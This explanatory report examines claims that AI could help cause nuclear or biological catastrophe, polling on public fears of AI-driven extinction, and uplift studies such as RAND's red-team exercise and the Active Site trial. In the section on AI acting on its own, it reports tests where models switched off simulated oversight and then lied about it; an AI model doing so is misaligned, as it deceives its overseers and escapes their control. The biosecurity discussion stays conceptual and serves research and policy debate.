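# Public and expert reactions to claims that AI could cause nuclear or biological catastrophe

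## What is being claimed about AI, nuclear weapons and biological weapons?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people normally need intelligence to do, such as answering questions, recognising patterns and making plans. Since 2022, researchers, heads of AI companies and government officials have warned that it could contribute to an epidemic, the spread of nuclear weapons, a nuclear war or the end of humanity. Nuclear weapons and biological weapons (microbes or toxins released to cause disease) existed for decades before today's AI systems, so the warnings concern what AI would add to existing dangers.

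What it would add differs a great deal from one warning to the next, although public argument often runs them together. There are at least six claims:

- a chatbot helps an untrained person make a known pathogen, that is, a disease-causing microbe;
- AI helps trained scientists or states design a worse one;
- a chatbot helps someone build a nuclear bomb;
- AI in military systems makes nuclear war likelier;
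- an AI acting on its own uses such weapons against humanity;
- AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

Even the biological part of this list is mixed. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

### Tools, uplift and tacit knowledge

A large language model is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models used in conversation. A biological design tool is a more specialised AI system that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes (organisms' full sets of genetic instructions). *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term and explained why the difference matters for security. Language models mainly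 let more people do what experts already can, while design tools mainly let experts do what nobody could do before. More than fifty specialists drew much the same distinction, between spreading existing abilities and amplifying those of experts, in a June 2025 discussion that forms the basis of the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

The tools also differ in how easy they are to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. This difference is shrinking because language models can now operate specialist software in response to requests in ordinary language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks.

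Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. A chatbot that repeats a textbook page gives no uplift to someone who can easily find the textbook, even if the page is alarming.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down, such as noticing why an experiment is failing. Sandbrink separates it into three types. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but haven't recorded. Communal knowledge comes from combining several specialities. An AI assistant might supply much of the weak and communal knowledge but do little for somatic knowledge. Seiichi Endo, the lead scientist of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, was a trained virologist with relevant written protocols, but he still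 failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him succeed, which is a reasonable guess.

### The two biological claims

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it caused a great stir on social media. Making a contagious biological weapon still takes rare expertise, but Amodei fears that AI, as "a genius in everyone's pocket", could remove this barrier, "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist".

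Amodei worries that AI would break the correlation between ability and motive by giving the "disturbed loner" an expert's ability to release a plague. He argues that people who already have this ability tend to have long training, stable careers and a lot to lose, and very few of them want to kill strangers, while people who do want to kill strangers mostly lack the skill and discipline.

In this scenario, a person carries out a biological attack with instruction from a chatbot. The chatbot must give correct advice despite safeguards designed to make it refuse, and the person must obtain materials, succeed at the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it in a way that infects people. The most direct evidence would come from uplift trials, in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless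 tasks with similar steps, and readers have to judge how closely those tasks resemble making a weapon. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from the studies available in September 2026 that AI does help, but mainly with work done on a computer, and that the need for hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How much danger this uplift adds depends on the chance of success without AI help. Doubling a beginner's chance of completing the whole process from one in ten thousand would still leave failure almost certain, whereas doubling it from one in five would be alarming.

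The claim about worse pathogens concerns those who already have training, whether a scientist with a grievance, a well-staffed terrorist group or a state weapons programme. The AI system they use is more likely to be a design tool than a chatbot. Some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink suggests that design tools might one day overcome it. States might also take a new interest in biological weapons. The United States left those it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. More predictable agents that were easier to aim would weaken those objections.

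Designing a new human pathogen with AI would require several achievements that Chan and colleagues treat as distinct: predicting what a protein does, designing one that works, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism from it, and producing an organism with hazardous properties. Researchers have come part of the way. They used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. No published study has experimentally validated an AI-designed new human pathogen. Such a study would be powerful evidence that AI can design one, but hardly anyone wants to see that experiment done, so the argument has to rely on harmless organisms and partial steps. It would count against the claim if designs kept failing in the laboratory, or worked only when they stayed close to what already exists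 in nature. Trials in which beginners fail at laboratory work have almost no bearing on this claim.

### The two nuclear claims

The idea that a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear bomb resembles the worry about home-made pathogens, but with a state or terrorist group instead of a loner. The main difference is that a pathogen multiplies by itself, whereas a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and which takes an industrial effort to produce. Amodei mentions nuclear technology only in passing, quoting the computer scientist Bill Joy's observation in 2000 that nuclear weapons had required both protected information and raw materials that were "effectively unavailable". A bomb-maker would have to acquire the material, produce a workable design, build the device and avoid detection throughout. Evidence that AI helped someone obtain the scarce material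 would strongly support the claim. A chatbot's correct explanation of fission is very weak evidence, since library books have covered the subject for decades.

Concerns about AI in military systems involve weapons that already exist, and governments and armed forces that could cause a catastrophe without intending to. They focus on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures that governments use to order, carry out or withhold a nuclear strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a roundtable of over sixty specialists, who sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from maintenance to the direction of forces, and judged that the risks varied widely between them. The roundtable raised three ways AI could lead to war. AI that combines data from early-warning sensors could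 contribute to a false alarm. Faster analysis could remove the delays that give leaders time to calm down and diplomats time to talk. And if AI could find a country's hidden missiles or submarines, that country might be tempted to fire its weapons before it lost them.

For any of these to end in war, the faulty or hurried advice has to reach the people in charge, they have to act on it, and the other safeguards have to fail. The best evidence would be records of how armed forces use AI and of false alarms it caused or caught, but much of this is secret, so researchers have turned to simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models acted as states and most of them produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. These experiments are evidence about how models behave in a game, and they are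 evidence about nuclear war only if there is some further reason to think that a government would give a model similar authority or let itself be guided by one. The paper also notes that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make catastrophic decisions in military use.

### An AI acting on its own

The last claimed route to harm is an attack by the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of human control. A system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against people's intentions, and operate where it has the access and permissions to do damage. To attack with biological or nuclear weapons, it would also have to get hold of them through robots, laboratories, hacked computers or human helpers.

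Laboratory tests provide evidence on whether models tend to misbehave. In some, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Critics reply that such tests practically invite bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may accidentally contain similar traps, though his essay also rejects the view that theory alone shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. Reliable ways to train models and inspect their inner workings would weaken the claim.

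Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up Amodei's concern as machines that could "build things autonomously and perpetually", with outputs ranging from words and videos to biological agents. Rejecting this claim does not refute the chatbot claim, though it is easy to think it does. A reader might argue that software has no wishes of its own, so a chatbot will no more set out to infect humanity than a robot vacuum cleaner will turn murderous, and conclude that the talk of AI and germs is science fiction.

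The claim that chatbots could help people make biological weapons assumes that a human wants to kill, so it could be true even if AI never develops such a wish. Amodei begins his discussion of biological misuse by supposing that the problem of disobedient AI has been solved and that the systems do what people ask. An obedient system could still help someone who wanted to kill. Refuting the claim would require other arguments, for instance that the advice is poor, that the safeguards hold, that beginners cannot manage the laboratory work, or that violent people prefer guns. Likewise, a trial showing that chatbots make people better at such work would not be a reason to expect AI to rebel.

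### AI "as dangerous as nuclear weapons"

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 made the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons famous. The comparison doesn't specify an attacker or the steps of an attack, and evidence can support or weaken it only once someone explains how the two are alike. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei uses it in two senses, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. In one passage, he says AI may transform politics as nuclear weapons transformed relations between states. In another, he says today's AI is more like cars, aeroplanes or drugs, which are useful but kill people when badly made, and that only later systems might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" in threatening humanity as a whole.

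The specialists at the nuclear roundtable found the analogy between AI and nuclear technology "informative and incomplete". Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and both have drawn enormous investment. But states developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build most AI commercially. The effects of a nuclear explosion are also well understood, while the dangers of AI are not. Anyone arguing that AI needs controls like those on uranium has to account for these differences.

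### Plausibility, probability and scale

Plausibility is how believable a claim seems to a reader, while probability is how likely the event is to happen. A claim can seem believable and still be unlikely, or the reverse. A story becomes easier to picture as its author fills in the steps, but each added step is another that can fail. If an attack needs five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attempt succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. Amodei remarks that "clean-sounding stories" about AI can easily turn out wrong. He is addressing people who think an AI takeover is inevitable, but the same caution applies to the story of a loner helped by a chatbot.

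An event that is very unlikely in any single attempt can become likely over many. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (an invented figure), ten independent attempts would give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give about 63 per cent. Amodei reasons in this way when adding up the risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". The argument depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Attempts are also not really independent, since an obstacle that stops one beginner may stop them all.

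The claims also differ in scale, from catastrophes that kill very many people to extinction, which would kill everyone. COVID-19 was a catastrophe, and the Federation of American Scientists puts its deaths at nine million or more, roughly one person in 900. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave some 80 million people alive. Amodei estimates that a biological attack with AI help might kill millions. His essay comes closest to extinction by biological means when it discusses "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In the worst case these might destroy all life on Earth, but the essay admits substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could make them and what they would do. An uplift trial cannot resolve that uncertainty. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction also has to show how the harm would reach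 every surviving group of people and why none of them could recover.

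## What do members of the public believe about these risks?

Many polls, most of them American, have asked whether AI might end humanity. Few have asked about a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen or about AI making nuclear war more likely, so there is very little evidence about what people in any country think of these more specific claims.

### The 2023 baseline

The polling company YouGov asked about AI and extinction twice in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in some AI research. In the first poll, 46 per cent of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of ...". An earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more likely to express concern. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from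 7 to 11 April, and again found that 46 per cent were concerned. In that poll, YouGov left the question about "profound risks" until later, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes.

AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned about world war. Fewer were concerned about a pandemic (53 per cent) or climate change (52 per cent). The causes ranked below AI were an act of God (42 per cent), an asteroid (37 per cent), a worldwide inability to have children (31 per cent) and an alien invasion (25 per cent).

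In the same month the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a list. It estimated that 42 per cent of the population would choose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI, which came last of the five causes named. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked people to name, without a list, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", in order of probability. In April 2023, 12 per cent mentioned AI, robots or computers.

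All the answers below come from Americans in that one month.

| Question about extinction | Pollster | Answer about AI |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will cause it? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to cause it, with no time limit? | YouGov | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is AI to cause it within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
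| How likely is AI to cause it within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which three events could cause it within 100 years? | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% mention AI |
| Which one cause is likeliest? | Rethink Priorities | 4% choose AI |

### Why the answers range from 4 to 46 per cent

Surveys of public concern are hard to interpret partly because "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that someone who ticks it may mean that AI is likely to end humanity, that it would be terrible if it did, or that the thought makes them anxious. When it asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, it estimated that 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all.

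People also readily say they are concerned. One in ten people in YouGov's second poll were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens. Before YouGov named any cause, 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general. After it named the causes, 66 per cent were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. More people say they are worried when a cause is named because it gives them something to picture.

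People's answers about likelihood depend on the deadline in the question. YouGov set no deadline, so respondents could say "somewhat likely" while thinking of the distant future. The share who thought AI extinction reasonably likely was half as large when Rethink Priorities asked about the next fifty years, and smaller still when it asked about the next ten. Some of that drop may come from the wording of the answer options, because Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely" is perhaps a stronger phrase than YouGov's "somewhat likely".

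Polls that ask people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list can miss concern about AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent for nuclear war and 10 per cent for AI will choose nuclear war, and the poll won't record that they also consider AI a serious risk. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reduced this problem by letting people choose up to three of eleven causes as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Among 1,128 US adult citizens polled on 14–16 August 2025, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 26 per cent a pandemic and 16 per cent robots or AI. Only 2 per cent chose an alien invasion, although a quarter had said in 2023 that they were at least somewhat concerned about one. Most of that quarter evidently weren't very worried, and the same is probably true of some of the 46 per cent who said the same about AI.

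People answer differently again when they have to think of the causes themselves. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain from 31 July to 2 August 2024, asking them to name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next century. It estimated that 9 per cent of Britons would mention AI, whereas about 17 per cent had picked it from a YouGov list in 2023. Climate change and pandemics were named more often unprompted (58 and 37 per cent) than they were picked from the list (38 and 29 per cent). This is partly because nearly everyone asked to name three things did so, while people given the list seem to have chosen about two. Giving more answers should have raised AI's figure too, which makes its fall more striking.

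Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities provides a little evidence for the second explanation. It also asked Americans what percentage of their compatriots thought AI extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 per cent, twice the 9 per cent who said they thought so themselves. If people guess others' opinions partly from their own, some respondents were holding back, though they may also just have guessed badly.

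When surveys ask for a percentage, the answers may not reflect what people believe. Elsey and Moss report that in another survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was around 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked for probabilities and found that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk at all.

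How a survey describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities estimated 48 per cent. The description can't explain the whole gap, because Rethink Priorities also offered finer-grained answer options, but the idea of machines that think for themselves does bring hostile robots to mind.

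Small changes in wording sometimes make no difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about pausing AI development: one with no arguments, one quoting the technology leaders' fears, and one that added the critics' reply. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent. In these polls the type of question has moved the answers much more than the arguments attached to it. (Some pollsters have instead shown people the Statement on AI Risk and asked whether they agree, but that measures their reaction to a message.)

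### Opinion in 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, followed several weeks of public warnings about rogue AI. It found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The difference between this combined 73 per cent and YouGov's 46 per cent does not measure a rise in fear, because the two polls worded their questions differently. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can worry about what AI "could potentially threaten" but might hesitate over YouGov's wording, that it "will cause the end of the human race".

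Headlines can exaggerate such answers further. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. All three articles probably describe the same poll. If so, they presented the same answers as a perceived risk, as fear and as terror within two days.

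The best way to measure change is to repeat a question word for word. When YouGov (2023) put its original question to 1,989 US adults on 20 November, 43 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 per cent in a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. Concern had therefore fallen, if anything, while AI systems improved. It has since risen, but unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

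A political gap has therefore opened where there was almost none. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the same split on 18–21 September, when 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have contributed, since voters often follow their party's leader, though these polls can't show that.

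The type of question also matters when comparing political parties. In the August 2025 poll that let people choose three causes of extinction, 18 per cent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats. But 56 per cent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, which left Republicans with more choices for other causes.

People who reported more familiarity with AI were more likely to be concerned. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49 per cent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the figure for everyone. Age probably explains part of this, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned in 2023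 and also tend to use AI more.

The Existential Risk Observatory has found the steadiest rise in the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction. It was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest survey. With 300 respondents, chance could move the last figure by about five points either way, so the growth since 2022 is too large to be chance alone. It is less clear that a quarter of all Americans would name AI, because the respondents are volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and may hear more about AI than most people do. The Observatory calls this "a rough measurement method" and doubts that the 24 per cent means much by itself. Readers of its results also pointed out that someone could know the AI argument well and still think three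 other causes more likely.

### Speed, jobs and priorities

Other polls that newspapers cite as evidence of alarm are about the pace of AI development, a milder concern than catastrophe. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Those who chose "too fast" included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, so the warnings in September seem not to have changed it.

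People can want AI to slow down without expecting a catastrophe. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note that losing control of AI was "once the stuff of science fiction" and has become a more pressing concern. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, and the people quoted in the article talk about everyday concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about jobs, including his own, and imagines driverless lorries running day and night. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found Americans hopeful about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and keener to slow AI than to stop it.

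General dislike of AI is an equally weak guide to beliefs about catastrophe. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 38 per cent of Americans felt negative about AI and 24 per cent felt positive, but only 16 per cent had picked it as one of the most likely causes of extinction. People can dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on their electricity bills or their children's homework.

Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the magazine The Argument, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but 25 per cent said so without placing AI among their two most important issues. Thus only about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction gave AI that priority, hardly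 more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did.

Some of the voters who believe that AI will kill everyone but rank it below the price of groceries may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent it. Others may never have thought about the matter before the pollster raised it. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions", and warned in 2023 that questions on a subject so new to most people could easily produce them. The gap between the 27 and the 6 per cent suggests that this is still a problem.

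### Biological and nuclear weapons

Few polls mention AI and weapons of mass destruction together. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress, reports one that does. The group's pollster asked 2,000 US adults on 6–11 September 2025 whether AI could be put to dangerous uses "in the next few years", and gave as examples "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of these, 63 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. The question covers too many dangers to be of much use. Anyone who believes that AI could help a blackmailer should answer yes, whatever they think about nuclear or biological weapons. Nor does a "yes" show whether the respondent had in mind a chatbot that helps a beginner or a design tool in a state laboratory.

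Broader questions suggest that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. MacKenzie, in *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks*, reports that 76 per cent of more than 2,000 registered voters thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States. That poll was conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy. "Harm" in this poll could mean anything from a fake video to an epidemic.

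Lists of extinction risks in surveys usually give AI and pandemics as separate causes, so they don't show whether people believe AI could cause a biological catastrophe. A person who fears an AI-assisted epidemic might choose either, or both. Elsey and Moss's British survey had a separate category for man-made pandemics, including bioterrorism, but an answer in that category would not reveal whether the person had AI in mind.

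In one large survey, the public seems to believe the opposite of what the warnings claim. In 2025 Seismic, an organisation that studies public attitudes to AI, asked 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland how they thought AI would affect various areas of life over the next five years. Respondents expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". People with high incomes were even more hopeful, although they might seem more likely to have heard the warnings.

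Respondents probably hadn't weighed up bioterrorism and decided, against expert fears, that AI would mostly help the defenders. The label "pandemic prevention" covers vaccines and early detection of the next COVID-19 as well as protection against a deliberate attack, and it mentions prevention rather than the threat. Many people probably took the question to be about medicine. YouGov's August 2025 poll fits this reading. In it, 43 per cent of Americans thought AI had been good for healthcare and medicine and 23 per cent thought it had been bad, whereas for international peace and security the figures were 14 and 36 per cent. Seismic might well have found the opposite mood if it had asked about "biological weapons". Its result does show that the phrase "AI and biosecurity" evidently doesn't make most people think of home-made biological weapons.

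Polls on whether AI should have any part in launching nuclear weapons are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns military AI in general. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 per cent of Americans opposed their country's development of autonomous weapons that use AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and in how much control humans had. Support fell as human control fell, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People would probably object even more to an AI system that could launch a nuclear missile by itself. Respondents were more relaxed about AI that gives advice, but specialists worry about AI that only advises a commander at least as much as about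 AI that could launch a missile by itself.

People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more willing to support its military uses, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as both dangerous and necessary, similar to how many people have long seen nuclear weapons.

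## Why do biologists disagree about whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen?

Biologists mostly agree that current chatbots can provide a lot of biological knowledge, but they disagree about why so few people make dangerous pathogens now. A chatbot could help if people fail because they lack knowledge, but it would make much less difference if they lack hands-on laboratory skill or if hardly anyone wants to try. Sceptics rely on four arguments, and since 2024 several groups have run experiments relevant to them.

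### The sceptics' arguments

The oldest argument is that a chatbot can't reveal much that a determined person couldn't look up, because the scientific papers and textbooks it was trained on are already public. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that finding the pieces is itself hard, and that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question to get a combined answer and hunting for the parts yourself. A beginner who searches the literature has to know the right terms, choose between methods that contradict each other, and notice what authors left out because their usual readers would know it. A chatbot can help with all of that if its answers are right.

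Sceptics now rely more on the argument that making a pathogen takes tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Living cells can die for reasons that a manual doesn't mention, and someone who has never seen a healthy culture may not notice that theirs is sick. An attacker with perfect instructions could therefore still fail.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision, or in weeks alone. By their estimate, learning to carry out a long procedure in the right order or recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest kinds of misuse need only skills that people pick up quickly.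 They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

This is convincing about basic technique but less so about the whole process of making a pathogen. Most of those students had teachers, stocked laboratories and classmates to ask, and they didn't have to work in secret. Sceptics would also say that an attacker couldn't avoid the problems that take years to master. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, base their view on the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is some evidence but not an experimental test.

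Another argument is based on the number of people who already have the skills. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concluded that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon."

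The reply is Amodei's point that ability and murderous intent seldom occur in the same person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adult in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could, and that 200,000 of a country's 250 million adults have the training. Probably none of the trained people would want to attack, but about 250 of the untrained people would. We should therefore expect almost no attacks by biologists in such a country, and their absence would not be reassuring if a chatbot gave everyone else a biologist's abilities. Sceptics can answer that most people who want to kill strangers would still choose a gun. With so few biological attacks on record, as Batalis noted, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

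Sceptics also cite groups that tried and failed. The cult Aum Shinrikyo could not turn anthrax into a weapon. It did make sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack could have killed hundreds or more if the cult had spread the sarin as it first planned. David Manheim told Transformer that its members "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how."

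Aum's history supports the sceptics' view that an attack can break down at many points. But poor planning is a problem a chatbot might help with, since planning is done in words. Götting said researchers understand planning less well because most tests of AI concern designing and producing a pathogen. Hailey Wingo of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre considers help with planning a bigger near-term risk than help with design. No published trial appears to have measured help with planning separately.

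### Written plans and exam questions

The early experiments involved only planning, with no laboratory work. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study, in which people play the attacker. Thirty-six participants, from novices to experts, planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. The plans made with one model scored slightly worse than those made without AI, and the plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans also had flaws that would probably have made them fail.

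This result is now mostly of historical interest, though newspapers and sceptics have often cited it. The participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to answer and were much weaker than today's. With 36 participants, the study also could have reliably detected only a large effect.

OpenAI ran a trial in the same period with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. With AI, the accuracy of answers rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students. These gains were not statistically significant either. OpenAI noted that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat and that the trial had not tested whether anyone could physically make one.

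In April 2025 a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, shifted the argument. SecureBio and its partners asked virologists to write questions about practical problems that arise in their own laboratories, which people usually learn to solve from colleagues. To score on a question, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the virologists had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities.

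Götting told Transformer that the result had shocked the team at first. Götting suggested that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, but a language model can hold them. If Götting is right, much of what sceptics call tacit is what Sandbrink calls "weak" tacit knowledge, which an AI assistant could pass on.

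The "94 per cent" is o3's percentile rank among the experts, though it is easily mistaken for its score. Under this strict marking, the experts scored about 22 per cent on average and o3 about 44 per cent, so it got more than half of the questions wrong. Chow's article in Time was headlined *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, but the model had only answered questions about laboratory work. The test undermines the claim that chatbots merely repeat textbooks, but it does not show whether a beginner could ask the right question or carry out the answer.

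### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models improve novices' performance in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the models were less likely to refuse questions they could answer.

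Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers told them what to achieve, but participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

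The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four by chance (P = 0.759), so the trial provided no evidence that AI helped people finish.

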